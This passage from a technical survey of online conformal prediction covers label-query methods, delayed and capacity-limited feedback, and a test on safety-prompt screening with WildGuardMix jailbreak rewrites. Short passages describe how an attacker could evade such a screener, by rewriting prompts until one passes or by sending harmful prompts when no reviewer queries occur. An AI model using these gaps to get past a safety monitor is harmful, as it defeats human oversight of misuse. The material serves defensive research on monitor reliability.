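Adding 1 to every total leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the system learns only from queries. With 10,000 rounds and 32 thresholds, it makes about 464 queries. Each query takes 8.3% off the weight of a threshold that would have missed. For β = 0.75, it takes 2.1% off the weight of the full set.

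### What β controls

β resembles a coverage target but works as a floor. Suppose that wider thresholds cover more of a stream, as in the second column below. The other columns give the average reward for three values of β.

| Threshold | Coverage | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 80% | **0.64** | 0.72 | 0.77 |
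| 0.6 | 88% | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 95% | 0.57 | **0.76** | 0.87 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 | **0.90** |

The best threshold covers 80% of cases for β = 0.5 and 95% for β = 0.75. For β = 0.9, it returns every label. The best threshold does at least as well as returning every label, so its coverage is at least β / (1 − (1 − β)r). This bound is above β unless r is 0 or β is 0 or 1.

Skalse and colleagues saw this in their own data, where the threshold with the highest reward was either 0 or 1 for many values of β. They call the choice of β delicate.

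### From regret to coverage

The expected regret of OCPQ is at most

(ln K)/η + εT + (η/ε)T.

The first term comes from starting with all thresholds equally likely, the second from the reward lost to queries, and the third from noise in the estimates. With the settings above, the sum is (2√(ln K) + 1) × T^(2/3).

The coverage guarantee follows in three steps. The full set earns β in every round, so the best threshold earns at least βT in total. The system therefore earns at least βT minus its regret. But it earns at most 1 in a round where it issues a set that contains the label, and nothing in any other round. The number of such rounds is thus at least βT minus the regret, and dividing by T gives

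expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln K) + 1) / T^(1/3).

Coverage here is the share of all rounds in which the system issued a set containing the right label, so a query counts as a miss. Coverage among the issued sets alone is at least as high.

Skalse and colleagues call this bound very similar to the one in Yang and colleagues' lemma, but that lemma, as printed, does not limit coverage. OCPQ's reward also has a fixed penalty on wide thresholds, whereas the size penalty in Yang and colleagues' loss shrinks as the horizon grows.

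The bound improves slowly. With 32 thresholds, the shortfall below β falls to 5 percentage points after about 843,000 rounds and to 1 point after about 105 million. An operator who wants to guarantee 90% coverage can raise β to offset the shortfall, but β cannot exceed 1, so no value of β is enough with fewer than about 105,000 rounds.

Querying slightly more often, at a rate of (ln K / T)^(1/3) with a matching η, would reduce the bound slightly. It would then fall to 5 points after about 750,000 rounds.

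These figures are for expected coverage. Skalse and colleagues also prove a high-probability bound for a single run. With 32 thresholds and a million rounds, the shortfall is at most 4.7 percentage points in expectation and at most 13.1 with 95% confidence.

### The older update with the same queries

Skalse and colleagues distinguish OCPQ from methods for intermittent feedback. But a system that queries at random with a known probability ε also receives intermittent feedback. After each query, it can check whether the set it would have issued contained the label, so it can run the weighted update of Zhao and colleagues with p = ε.

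The decision to query does not depend on the threshold, so issued sets have the same expected miss rate as the sets the system would have issued in query rounds. The earlier bound on the expected error rate therefore applies.

The guarantees differ greatly at 6,404 rounds, the length of one stream that Skalse and colleagues tested, and the corresponding query rate of 5.4%. For β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, OCPQ guarantees expected coverage of about 0.48. The weighted update with α = 0.25 and a step of 0.005 guarantees about 0.68, again counting queries as misses.

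The T^(2/3) limit is consistent with this because it applies to regret, not coverage. OCPQ's advantage must lie in its regret guarantee, which limits how much worse it does than the threshold that best balances coverage and tightness. A constant-step update has no useful regret guarantee. Skalse and colleagues did not test the weighted update, so it is unclear which method gives smaller sets.

### Digits and photographs

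The first experiments used networks trained on one dataset and tested on another. A network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, was tested on digits from US mail and on corrupted versions of MNIST. Networks trained on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were tested on corrupted versions of those datasets. The grid had six thresholds, and each setting had ten runs.

Coverage always exceeded both the theoretical bound and the accuracy of the network's top prediction. It was often well above the bound, which made the sets larger than the user asked for. OCPQ still balanced coverage and set size better than a predictor that returns all labels in a random share of rounds and none in the rest. Two alternative rewards with steeper penalties for wide thresholds made little difference.

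In another test, the stream switched from 10,000 ordinary photographs to 20,000 corrupted ones. The switch affected coverage and set size, but OCPQ recovered quickly. Coverage stayed above the bound, which is 0.48 for 30,000 rounds with β = 0.6 and six thresholds.

Skalse and colleagues also compared OCPQ with a general algorithm for partial monitoring, again by Lattimore and Szepesvári, on four synthetic streams. The general algorithm had lower regret on all four, but it has to solve an optimisation problem in every round, and its query rate is hard to bound in advance.

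### Safety prompts

The application closest to the screening service used WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts that includes ordinary requests and versions rewritten to get past a safeguard. The task was to assign each prompt to one of 14 classes, one for safe prompts and 13 for risks. The classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model, trained for this task on 10,719 ordinary prompts and no rewritten ones. On a separate test set, it correctly classified 78.5% of ordinary prompts and 59.1% of rewritten ones.

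OCPQ then ran on 8,584 ordinary and 6,404 rewritten prompts as two separate streams. It queried labels for about 4.9% of the ordinary prompts and 5.4% of the rewritten ones, or roughly 420 and 345 labels. Coverage stayed above the bound on both streams, but the rewritten prompts needed larger sets for the same coverage.

The number of thresholds mattered more than the bound suggests. These are the results for rewritten prompts with β = 0.75:

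| Thresholds | Guaranteed coverage | Measured coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.776 | 5.75 classes |
| 64 | 0.48 | 0.721 | 2.99 classes |

The finer grid nearly halved the size of the sets and lowered coverage by less than six percentage points. Grids with up to 2,048 thresholds gave about the same results as the one with 64. About 76% of the sets issued with 64 thresholds, excluding queries, contained the right class. A set of three classes may be of little use to the service if it includes both "safe" and a serious risk.

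A stream of this length is also too short for OCPQ to settle on one threshold. With 64 thresholds, OCPQ still draws the best one only about seven times as often, at the end of the run, as one whose average reward is 0.05 lower. Two users who send the same prompt could therefore get sets of very different sizes.

Skalse and colleagues compared OCPQ, now with 32 thresholds, to Gibbs and Candès's version of the 2021 update, which received the label after every prediction. Gibbs and Candès's version gave smaller sets at the same coverage, but Skalse and colleagues found the gap surprisingly small, given that OCPQ received only about one label in twenty.

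The comparison put both methods at a disadvantage. It counted OCPQ's queries as misses, which lowered OCPQ's coverage by about five points. The other method converted its changing target into a threshold using a fixed list of scores from 2,141 ordinary prompts, which made it less suited to the rewritten prompts.

### Adjusting β during the run

Because coverage often ends up above β, Skalse and colleagues developed an adaptive version that changes β over time. It divides the run into periods, each as long as all earlier ones together, for example 1,000 rounds, then another 1,000, then 2,000 and 4,000. At the start of each period it resets the weights and sets

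β = 2 × target − coverage so far,

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the target is 80% and coverage so far is 90%, the next β is 0.7. Coverage of 70% in the next period would bring the overall average to exactly 80%.

The system can't observe its past coverage, so it estimates that coverage from the queries. From each query, it learns how likely it was to issue a set containing the label, and it divides this probability by ε.

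The adaptive version also has a tighter guarantee, because β has already compensated for earlier shortfalls and only the regret of the last period matters. This multiplies the shortfall by 0.63, so with 32 thresholds it reaches the 5-point mark after about 211,000 rounds, a quarter of the earlier figure.

Capping β at 1 adds a further term if early coverage is very poor. With a target of 90% and coverage of 70% in the first half, β would have to be 1.1, so the cap leaves overall coverage 5 points below the target. Skalse and colleagues prove that this term is zero with high probability once the periods are long enough.

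In the image tests, the adaptive version's coverage was closer to the target, especially on the harder datasets, and its prediction sets were smaller. Its guarantee is still only a lower limit on coverage, so coverage can stay above the target, whereas the 2021 bound limits the gap on both sides.

The settings of ε and η require knowing T in advance. If T is unknown, OCPQ can restart with horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which multiplies the regret bound by at most 2.71. OCPQ can also handle labels that arrive late by alternating among several copies of the algorithm.

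### Choosing when to query

A screening service would naturally send its most doubtful prompts to the reviewer, but OCPQ ignores the prompt when it decides whether to query. Skalse and colleagues also analysed a version whose query probability q(t) can depend on the input and the past. Its regret is at most

(ln K)/η + the expected sum of q(t) + η × the expected sum of 1/q(t).

For a fixed total number of queries, the last sum is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. For example, if the service queries every case at a rate of 10%, the average of 1/q(t) is 10. If it queries half of the cases at a rate of 2% and the other half at 18%, the overall rate is still 10%, but the average of 1/q(t) rises to 27.8 because the rarely queried half has very large weights.

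An adversary could put the informative cases in that half. Skalse and colleagues conclude that adaptive querying cannot improve regret or coverage in the worst case, but their proof shows only that querying at a constant rate minimises the upper bound on regret, which is a weaker claim. No way of choosing queries can make worst-case regret grow more slowly than T^(2/3), though a better method could still lower the constant factor.

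When the data are less adversarial, a forecaster can save many labels by choosing carefully when to request them. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, varied the query probability from round to round in label-efficient prediction while keeping a worst-case guarantee. In simulations with 225 experts and 50,000 rounds, the forecaster requested far fewer than 50,000 labels, and its regret was only slightly higher than with all of them.

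### Data fixed in advance

The theorems for OCPQ assume that the whole stream of inputs and labels is fixed before the first round. Whoever fixes it may know the classifier, the algorithm and the target, but can't react to what the system does. The theorems therefore don't cover an attacker who rewrites a prompt until one version gets through, a case Skalse and colleagues leave to future work. Gangrade and colleagues' guarantee already covers such attackers, though for a different comparison.

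The assumption matters for regret against the best threshold in hindsight, because that threshold may depend on the system's random draws if the data react to them. The bound on expected coverage needs a weaker assumption because it compares OCPQ only with the full set, which earns β in every round whatever the data. Each round's estimates are unbiased given all earlier rounds, so the same proof works against an attacker who has seen all past actions.

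But the attacker must not know whether the next case will be a query. If reviewers work only during the day and the system makes no queries at night, an attacker can send harmful prompts then, when the system cannot learn from them.

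## 2021 to September 2026: outcomes that arrive late

A forecaster who predicts deaths four weeks ahead eventually sees every outcome, but has issued many more forecasts by the time each one arrives. Gibbs and Candès left this case open in 2021.

Let d be the delay, so that the outcome of round t arrives at the end of round t + d. The 2021 update covers the case d = 0.

Research on online learning had already covered delays, but it measured performance by regret. Wang and Simeone trace this work to a 2009 paper by Langford, Smola and Zinkevich, who showed that under a fixed delay the regret of gradient descent grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Quanrud and Khashabi extended the analysis to arbitrary delays in 2015. Low regret does not guarantee the right miss rate, so coverage needed a separate proof.

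### A separate level for each hour ahead

Hallberg Szabadváry (2024) studied forecasts made several steps ahead in *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online*. Every hour, a model predicts electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria for each of the next five hours. The method keeps five adjustable target miss rates, one for each hour ahead, and updates each rate when the corresponding outcome arrives. The outcome for the one-hour forecast arrives before the next forecast is made (d = 0), while the outcome for the five-hour forecast arrives four rounds late (d = 4).

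With separate levels, the user can accept more misses further ahead, where high coverage requires wide intervals. The table compares a target miss rate of 10% for every hour with targets that rise from 10% to 30%. Widths are in the dataset's units.

| Hours ahead | Misses, 10% target | Mean width | Rising target | Misses | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 0.54 | 10% | 10.2% | 0.54 |
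| 2 | 10.2% | 0.99 | 15% | 14.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 9.6% | 1.21 | 20% | 19.4% | 0.91 |
| 4 | 9.1% | 1.49 | 25% | 24.3% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 8.7% | 1.71 | 30% | 29.5% | 1.01 |

In a third run, larger steps for the later hours brought the miss rates slightly closer to their targets, but the levels for hours four and five then swung widely.

Hallberg Szabadváry uses the 2021 bound for each hour without adding a term for the delay, which makes it slightly too optimistic. A level that is updated late can leave its normal range by several steps instead of one, because more corrections in the same direction are still pending. For the five-hour forecasts, the missing term is only 4/T, or 0.2 percentage points after 2,000 rounds. For a delay of 50 rounds, it can exceed the rest of the bound.

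### One shared threshold

Each of the five levels follows the simplest rule for late outcomes, which is to keep one threshold and move it whenever an outcome arrives:

r(t+1) = r(t) + η × the sum of (err(s) − α) over all rounds s whose outcomes arrive in round t.

The outcomes may come in any order or in batches, and the rule does not need to know the delay. If d is the longest delay, Wang and Simeone's bound for this rule is

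|average error − α| ≤ B/(ηT) + (d + 1)/T.

The proof follows an imaginary threshold v that already includes the pending outcomes. It starts at v(1) = r(1) and moves immediately after each round:

v(t+1) = v(t) + η(err(t) − α).

No one can compute v in time to use it, but the intermediate values still cancel as they did in 2021, so

average error − α = (v(T+1) − v(1)) / (ηT).

The remaining step is to show that v stays bounded. In round t, at most d earlier outcomes are pending, and v differs from the real threshold r only by the corrections for those outcomes. Each correction raises the threshold by η(1 − α) or lowers it by ηα, so v(t) is at most ηd(1 − α) above r(t) and at most ηdα below it.

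The imaginary threshold rises only after a miss. The real set missed, so r(t) was below B and v(t) was below B + ηd(1 − α), and the rise adds another η(1 − α). It falls only after a hit, when r(t) was at least 0 and v(t) at least −ηdα, and the fall subtracts another ηα. Hence v always stays between

−η(d + 1)α and B + η(d + 1)(1 − α).

Since v starts between 0 and B, it can move by at most B + η(d + 1). Dividing by ηT gives the bound. Wang and Simeone reach the same result by ending the run with d extra rounds in which only late outcomes arrive.

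The bound counts every miss up to round T, including those that no one has seen yet. But it requires every outcome to arrive eventually, so it doesn't cover harms that people never report or cases that an operator lacks the capacity to follow up.

### Copies that take turns

Another solution, which works for any method that needs immediate outcomes, is to run d + 1 copies of the method in rotation. With a delay of d = 50 rounds, the first copy handles rounds 1, 52, 103 and so on. The outcome of each copy's last round arrives before its next one, so each copy runs as if there were no delay.

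Every guarantee for the original method then holds for each copy, but over T/(d + 1) rounds instead of T. How much this weakens a guarantee depends on how quickly the guarantee improves with time. If one copy's regret grows like √T, the total for 51 copies is 51 × √(T/51), about 7 times the regret without delay. For a method whose regret grows like T^(2/3), such as Skalse and colleagues' OCPQ, the factor is 3.7. A coverage bound of the form C/T weakens most, because it grows by the full factor of 51.

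El Halabi and Brandt (2026) analysed a rule with this structure in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*. The rule computes each new level from the level and outcome of d + 1 rounds earlier. The levels therefore form d + 1 interleaved sequences, and corrections to one sequence never carry over to the others.

If each sequence starts at level a, the 2021 bound limits its coverage gap over K rounds to

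(max(a, 1 − a) + η) / (ηK).

A sequence with K of the T rounds contributes its gap times K/T to the overall gap, so K cancels. Adding up the d + 1 contributions gives

|average error − α| ≤ (d + 1)(max(a, 1 − a) + η) / (ηT).

### Is the difference in the method or the proof?

Take B = 1, η = 0.05, T = 2,000, d = 50, and a starting level of 0.1, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.9. The shared threshold's bound is 1/100 + 51/2,000 = 0.036. The bound for the interleaved sequences is 51 × 0.95/100 = 0.48. (El Halabi and Brandt count immediate feedback as a delay of 1, so the delay in their formula is 51.)

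Most of the 0.48 is slack in the proof. A sequence that starts at level 0.1 reaches full sets after three misses, so it can never exceed its target number of misses by more than 2.9. Across all 51 sequences, that allows at most 148 extra misses, or 7.4 percentage points. The miss rate also cannot fall more than 10 points below a target of 10%. For the shared threshold, the limits on v give tighter bounds: from this start, it can end at most 2.4 points above the target and 1.2 points below it.

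However, part of the difference is real. Suppose the data become so easy that even a threshold of 0 would suffice. Each interleaved sequence needs 180 hits to lower its threshold from 0.9 to 0, so the system can run for 51 × 180 = 9,180 rounds without a miss. The gap is then 10 points and the bound is 10.6 points, so the factor of d + 1 is nearly exact. The shared threshold's bound after the same number of rounds is 0.8 points.

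The difference arises because each outcome moves the shared threshold for all later rounds, but moves only one of the 51 interleaved thresholds. The average of the interleaved thresholds therefore moves by only η/51 per outcome. A shared threshold with a step of 0.05/51, or about 0.001, would move just as slowly, and its bound after 2,000 rounds would be 0.54. The factor thus comes from the method when step sizes are equal, but it nearly disappears when the thresholds move at the same average speed.

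A good starting level also reduces the difference. Gibbs and Candès calculated that, with stable data, the early coverage gap is proportional to the distance between the starting level and the right one. Each interleaved sequence has to close this distance separately.

### What a good average hides

Suppose a system starts with a threshold of 0.5, set from old data, but every true answer now scores 0.9. With no delay and η = 0.05, the system would miss nine times in a row and then about once every ten rounds.

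With a delay of 50 rounds, the shared threshold stays at 0.5 for 51 rounds, and every set misses. The first corrections then arrive, and after eight more misses the threshold passes 0.9. Another 50 corrections have yet to arrive, and each raises the threshold by 0.045. It climbs to 3.2, although no score exceeds 1. Hits lower it by only 0.005 each, so the system returns every possible answer for about 480 rounds. In round 562 the threshold falls below 0.9 again, and a new series of 56 misses begins.

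Over the first 561 rounds, the miss rate was 10.5%, close to the 10% target, but the system spent nearly all of that time either missing every answer or returning all of them.

The interleaved sequences don't overshoot, but each has to miss nine times separately, so the system misses in each of the first 459 rounds. After 2,000 rounds its miss rate is 31%, compared with 11% for the shared threshold.

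The threshold can also keep overshooting in less extreme cases than identical scores, such as when scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The right threshold is then 0.9, and the average correction shrinks as the threshold approaches it. A standard stability calculation that replaces each miss with its probability shows that with d = 50, the swings die out only if the step size η is below about π/(2d + 1) = 0.031. With η = 0.05, the threshold settles into a cycle of about 220 rounds, moving between roughly 0.7 and 1.3. The chance of a miss rises to 30% at the lowest point, and the system returns full sets almost half the time.

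The long-run bound does not reflect this problem, because it always tightens as the step grows. With a step of η = 0.007, the shared threshold approaches 0.9 without overshooting and closes 63% of the remaining distance about every 68 rounds. The interleaved sequences with η = 0.05 need about 1,000 rounds to close the same share. The shared threshold behaves far better with the smaller step than with η = 0.05, yet its bound after 2,000 rounds is 0.097, almost three times as large.

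### Using information that arrives sooner

A method can also try to predict forecast errors before the late outcomes arrive. Errors in forecasts made at the same time are related, because a model that forecasts too low for the first hour often carries that error into its forecast for the second. Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, showed that, to a first approximation, the error several steps ahead is a weighted sum of the errors at earlier steps of the same forecast, plus a new random shock.

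Their method, AcMCP, uses this pattern to predict the next error at each horizon and shifts the interval accordingly. It still adjusts a separate threshold for each horizon as late hits and misses arrive, and an extra term counteracts the accumulated coverage error when it becomes too large. The long-run coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the error predictions. It limits only undercoverage, and the limit depends on the horizon and the length of the run.

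In forecasts of electricity demand and spending on eating out, AcMCP often gave narrower intervals than a version that ignores the links between horizons, with similar coverage. The gain was clearest at longer horizons. It was not consistent against an adaptive method whose step size Wang and Hyndman had tuned on the test data.

Related series can also supply fresh information. Tu and Giesecke forecast Tokyo share returns with a threshold based on the US trading session that has just ended, so the prediction sets can widen after a volatile day in New York, before any Tokyo outcome arrives.

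### The chance of a miss at a single time

Since the long-run average can hide such swings, El Halabi and Brandt also bounded the error at a single time. Let m(t) be the chance of a miss in round t, given the current state of the environment and the level in use. Let D be the average distance between the right level in one round and the right level d + 1 rounds later. Then

expected value of (m(t) − α)² ≤ L(1 + η)D/η + Lη/2,

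where L is the fastest rate at which the chance of a miss changes with the level.

The first term is the error due to outdated feedback, and the second is the error due to a level that keeps moving. The 2021 version of this result, by Gibbs and Candès, has the same form but compares neighbouring rounds. Here, each interleaved sequence includes only every (d + 1)th round, so the bound uses the change over d + 1 rounds instead of the change over one.

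The result needs much stronger assumptions than the long-run bound. The environment must follow a hidden Markov chain, so its next state depends only on its present one. The system must have run long enough for its statistical behaviour to stop changing, an assumption that a single permanent shift violates. The chance of a miss must change smoothly with the level, and each state must have exactly one level that gives a miss rate of α.

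Even then, the bound is loose. The best step is √(2D). If L = 1 and the right level changes by only 0.0001 on average over the delay, the step and the bound are both 0.014. The square root of the bound is 0.12, so the chance of a miss may typically be 12 percentage points away from a target of 10%. The bound grows roughly like √D, so it doubles if the right level changes four times as much over the delay.

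### Delay relative to memory

A ten-round delay matters little if conditions last for hundreds of rounds, but it makes feedback nearly useless if they last for two. El Halabi and Brandt therefore divided the time from forecast to outcome, d + 1 rounds, by the memory of the forecast errors. Memory, whose definition depends on what persists, is the number of rounds it takes for dependence on the past to fall to 37% (1/e) of its initial strength.

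| Simulated process | What persists | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1): each error is φ times the last one plus noise | The error itself | −1/ln φ |
| GARCH(1,1): calm and volatile periods alternate | The squared error | −1/ln(a + b), where a and b are the weights of the last squared error and the last variance |
| Markov switching: two hidden regimes, each of which continues with probability p | The regime | −1/ln(2p − 1) |

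For φ = 0.95, the memory is 19.5 rounds. For p = 0.99, it is 49.5 rounds, although a regime lasts 100 rounds on average.

The main simulations ran for 7,000 rounds with a target miss rate of 10%, and outcomes arrived after 1 to 40 rounds. El Halabi and Brandt measured performance by the interval score, which is the width of the interval plus 20 times the distance by which it misses the outcome. Lower scores are better. For each setting, they picked a step size with a nearly optimal score and, where possible, at least 89% coverage. A user could not choose the step size this way in advance.

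To test whether the ratio explains performance, they grouped the results by delay and then by ratio, and compared how much the scores varied within each group. If it does, processes with different memories but the same ratio should have similar scores.

| Process | Reduction in scatter with the ratio in place of the delay |
|---|---|
| AR(1) | 79% |
| GARCH(1,1) | 46% |
| Markov switching, mean changes | 9% |
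| Markov switching, variance changes | 27% |
| Markov switching, both change | 10% |

The ratio of delay to memory worked best for AR(1) errors. When the delay was much shorter than the memory, large steps let the intervals follow the errors. With φ = 0.99 and immediate feedback, the score was about 2.3, compared with 4.15 for independent errors of the same variance. Part of that gain came from undercoverage, since coverage was only 83% to 86%. When the ratio was near 1, most of the advantage was gone and the best step size had fallen sharply.

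When the errors were independent, the delay made no difference at any step size. Larger steps only worsened the score, by about 7% over most of the range tested, because there was nothing to adapt to.

The GARCH results had no such turning point at a ratio of 1. In the most persistent case, with a memory of 99.5 rounds, the score rose from 3.86 with immediate feedback to 4.59 with a 40-round delay. It became worse than the score for independent errors at a delay of between 5 and 10 rounds, when the ratio was still at or below 0.1.

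With Markov switching, the ratio said little about the overall score. It did predict how often the regime would differ between forecast and outcome. For two equally common regimes this probability is

½ × (1 − e^(−ratio)),

or 32% at a ratio of 1. An interval suited to a calm regime is then too narrow if the outcome falls in a volatile one.

This made the ratio more useful for the narrower question of whether to scale intervals by current volatility. El Halabi and Brandt gave the method the true volatility at the time of the forecast. Scaling generally helped when the delay was shorter than the memory, but the benefit disappeared as the delay approached the length of the memory. Here the ratio reduced the scatter by 50% for GARCH and by more than 80% for the two switching processes with changing variance.

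They then repeated the test with the true volatility at the time of the outcome, which no real forecaster could know, and the benefit of scaling no longer disappeared. In the most persistent GARCH case, at a ratio of 3, scaling cut the score by about 20%. The harm at long delays therefore came mainly from outdated volatility, so a good volatility forecast could recover some of the loss.

The severity of the worst stretches of undercoverage or overcoverage also could not be predicted from the ratio alone. El Halabi and Brandt searched each run for the 100 or 250 consecutive rounds with the largest coverage gap. For AR(1) errors, this gap grew with the ratio, but at the same ratio it was larger for processes with longer memories.

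A sudden shift has no memory to measure, so El Halabi and Brandt measured how long coverage took to recover. They changed the mean or the spread of the errors for 800 rounds and then changed it back. Longer delays generally caused deeper drops in coverage, but coverage did not always take longer to recover. After the mean moved by four standard deviations, recovery took 131 rounds with a delay of 5 rounds and 114 rounds with a delay of 40. The larger steps chosen for the longest delays may explain this. Averaging coverage over 100 rounds also blurs the differences in recovery time, because each miss affects the average for that long.

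The system computes each interval from a list of recent errors, so it also adapts as new errors replace old ones. Shortening the list from 250 errors to 100 sped up recovery in 24 of 28 settings after a change in the mean, because outdated errors dropped out sooner. After a change in spread, recovery was faster with the longer list in 27 of 35 settings. The step sizes chosen for the shorter list were much smaller in that case, which probably slowed the correction.

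## November 2026: late outcomes when only some cases can be followed up

A shared threshold can handle late outcomes only if every outcome eventually arrives. If outcomes take up to 50 rounds, the system may have to follow 51 cases at once. A hospital may lack the staff to follow that many patients, and a company that pays people to check a chatbot's answers can afford only a limited number of checks at a time. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) notes that data often arrive faster than people can label them.

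Wang and Simeone therefore let a system follow at most K cases at once. To observe a case's outcome, the system must follow the case continuously from the prediction until the outcome arrives. Cases it drops early or never follows still count towards the average loss.

*Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2025) had introduced this limit in work on regret. One of its examples is a website that can keep only a few sessions open while it waits to see which visitors buy something. Wang and Simeone needed a guarantee for the average loss instead.

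### A random follow-up time for each case

Their method is called capacity-aware online conformal risk control (CA-OCRC). In each round, after issuing a prediction set, the system does the following:

1. It drops every case whose follow-up time has run out.
2. It draws a random follow-up time for the new case, which may be "none".
3. It takes on the new case if the draw allows it and one of the K places is free.
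4. For each outcome that arrives after a delay of a rounds, it moves the threshold by η(L − α)/F(a). L is the loss, and F(a) is the probability of drawing a follow-up time of at least a rounds.

The table shows five rounds with K = 2. The outcomes of cases 1 to 4 are due at the end of rounds 4, 5, 4 and 4, respectively. The delays and the resulting decisions match an example by Wang and Simeone, with follow-up times chosen to fit.

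| Round | Follow-up time drawn | What happens | Outcome received | Cases still followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 rounds | Case 1 enters | None | 1 |
| 2 | 4 rounds | Case 2 enters | None | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 3 rounds | Case 3 finds no room | None | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 1 round | Case 1 runs out of time, case 4 enters | Case 4 | 2 |
| 5 | None | The system does not follow case 5 | Case 2 | None |

The system misses the outcomes of cases 1 and 3. Cases 1 and 2 both had a delay of three rounds. If half of all draws are at least that long, the outcome of case 2 counts twice, to represent case 1 as well. No outcome represents case 3, because case 3 had no chance of being followed once both places were taken.

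Empty and full sets need no follow-up, because their losses are known in advance. The system updates the threshold immediately with a weight of 1 and leaves the follow-up place free for another case. This also limits how far the threshold can overshoot. Once the threshold passes B, every new set is full, so the system starts no new follow-ups. Only the cases it is already following can raise the threshold further, and there are at most K + 1 of them.

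With K = 1 and no follow-up beyond the current round, the problem reduces to intermittent feedback.

### Following more cases or keeping places free

Let d be the longest possible delay, which the system must know, and let ℓ be the mean follow-up time drawn, with "none" counted as zero. If ℓ is at most K, the gap between the expected average loss and α is at most

B/(ηT) + (K + 1)/(F(d)T) + e^(K − ℓ) × (ℓ/K)^K.

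The first term is the usual contribution from moving the threshold away from its starting point. The second comes from the K + 1 outcomes that can still push the threshold out of its normal range, each with a weight of up to 1/F(d). The third bounds the number of rounds in which all K places are taken and counts each of those rounds at the largest possible error.

The second term depends only on F(d), the chance of following a case for the full d rounds. Any shorter follow-up uses tracking capacity without raising F(d). The best rule for unknown delays is therefore to follow each case for all d rounds with some probability p and otherwise not at all.

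For example, take 4,000 rounds, a longest delay of 100 rounds and four places:

| Chance of follow-up p | Cases followed, on average | Second term | Third term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 8 | 0.625 | 0.0003 | 0.63 |
| 0.85% | 34 | 0.147 | 0.048 | 0.19 |
| 2% | 80 | 0.063 | 0.462 | 0.52 |

The middle row is close to the optimum but still too cautious, because the third term overstates how often the places fill up. Even if every outcome took the full 100 rounds, all four places would be taken only about 1% of the time, not 4.8%.

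### How the gap shrinks

Ignoring constants, the second term is (d/T)/ℓ and the third is ℓ^K. They are equal when ℓ^(K + 1) = d/T, and both are then (d/T)^(K/(K + 1)). With the constants included, Wang and Simeone obtain a bound of

B/(ηT) + (2e + 1) × (d/T)^(K/(K + 1)).

With unlimited follow-up, the corresponding term is (d + 1)/T. A single place gives a rate of √(d/T), and each additional place brings the exponent closer to 1. About ln(T/d) places are enough to match the unlimited rate up to a constant. For a million rounds and a delay of 100, that means about nine places instead of 101, but the bound is about 16 times as large as with unlimited follow-up.

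The bound is of little use in shorter runs. At T/d = 40, the second part of the formula is 1.02 for K = 1, which rules out nothing because losses never exceed 1. For K = 4 it is 0.34, so with a target of 10% the average loss could be as high as 44%. Optimising p directly lowers the second part to 0.68 for K = 1 and 0.19 for K = 4, compared with about 0.025 for unlimited follow-up.

The term B/(ηT) also makes it hard to choose the step size η. At p = 0.85%, each observed outcome has a weight of about 118. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, one observed miss raises the threshold by 5.3, and the system returns full sets for roughly the next 1,000 rounds. Reducing η to 0.0005 would cut the jump to 0.05 but raise B/(ηT) to 0.5.

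The bound also applies only to the expected loss. With 34 outcomes in 4,000 rounds, chance can shift a single run's miss rate by about five percentage points if most sets are neither empty nor full.

### A design that needs only two places

The exponent K/(K + 1) comes from this method and isn't inherent to the problem. *Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) describes a simpler design for a known, fixed delay d. The system divides the run into blocks of d + 1 rounds, repeats one action throughout each block, and follows one randomly chosen round per block. Each outcome arrives before the end of the next block, so the system never has to follow more than two rounds at once.

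They used this design to bound regret, but it also works for a conformal threshold. The system keeps the threshold fixed within each block. At the end of the following block, it moves the threshold by η(d + 1)(L − α), where L is the loss of the chosen case. On average, this equals the sum of the ordinary corrections for the whole block, provided that the data do not react to the choice. At most two such corrections can carry the threshold beyond its normal range, so over a whole number of blocks the expected gap is at most

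B/(ηT) + 2(d + 1)/T.

This holds for any delays up to d. In the example with 4,000 rounds, the second term is 0.05, compared with 0.19 for CA-OCRC with four places. Each outcome still has a weight of 101, so the large jumps and the variation between runs remain. Wang and Simeone did not test this design.

### When the system knows the delays

If delays are independent draws from a known distribution, the system can follow more cases, because a place becomes free as soon as an outcome arrives. The best rule then depends on how likely an outcome is to arrive at each age of a case, relative to the room the case takes up while it waits. Wang and Simeone call this ratio κ(a) and set

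F(a) = min(1, θ√κ(a)),

where θ controls how many cases the system follows overall. The system tends to drop cases at ages when few outcomes still arrive. If outcomes become more likely the longer a case has waited, dropping it midway makes no sense. The rule then keeps a fixed share of cases up to a maximum follow-up time.

The bound now depends on the mean delay instead of the longest one, but its constant grows as the target becomes stricter. The constant was 2e + 1, or about 6.4, and is now about 13 for a 10% target and 135 for a 1% target. The guarantee therefore improves only slightly unless the mean delay is much shorter than the longest.

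### Four tests with simulated delays

Wang and Simeone used real datasets but simulated the delays, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. They compared CA-OCRC to unlimited follow-up and to a simple rule that follows only the K most recent cases.

| Task | Loss | Target | Rounds | Mean and longest delay | Places the simple rule needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking tumours in medical images | Share of tumour pixels missed | 10% | 2,151 | 32 and 150 | 8 |
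| Answering questions | Mismatch between the right answer and the closest one in the set | 30% | 3,610 | 30 and 100 | 16 |
| Classifying images | Distance from the right class in a tree of categories | 2% | 20,000 | 16 and 100 | Never met the target |
| Choosing radio beams | Share of signal quality lost | 20% | 20,000 | 20 and 100 | Never met the target |

Delays were independent in the first two tasks. In the other two they were correlated, so long delays came in runs.

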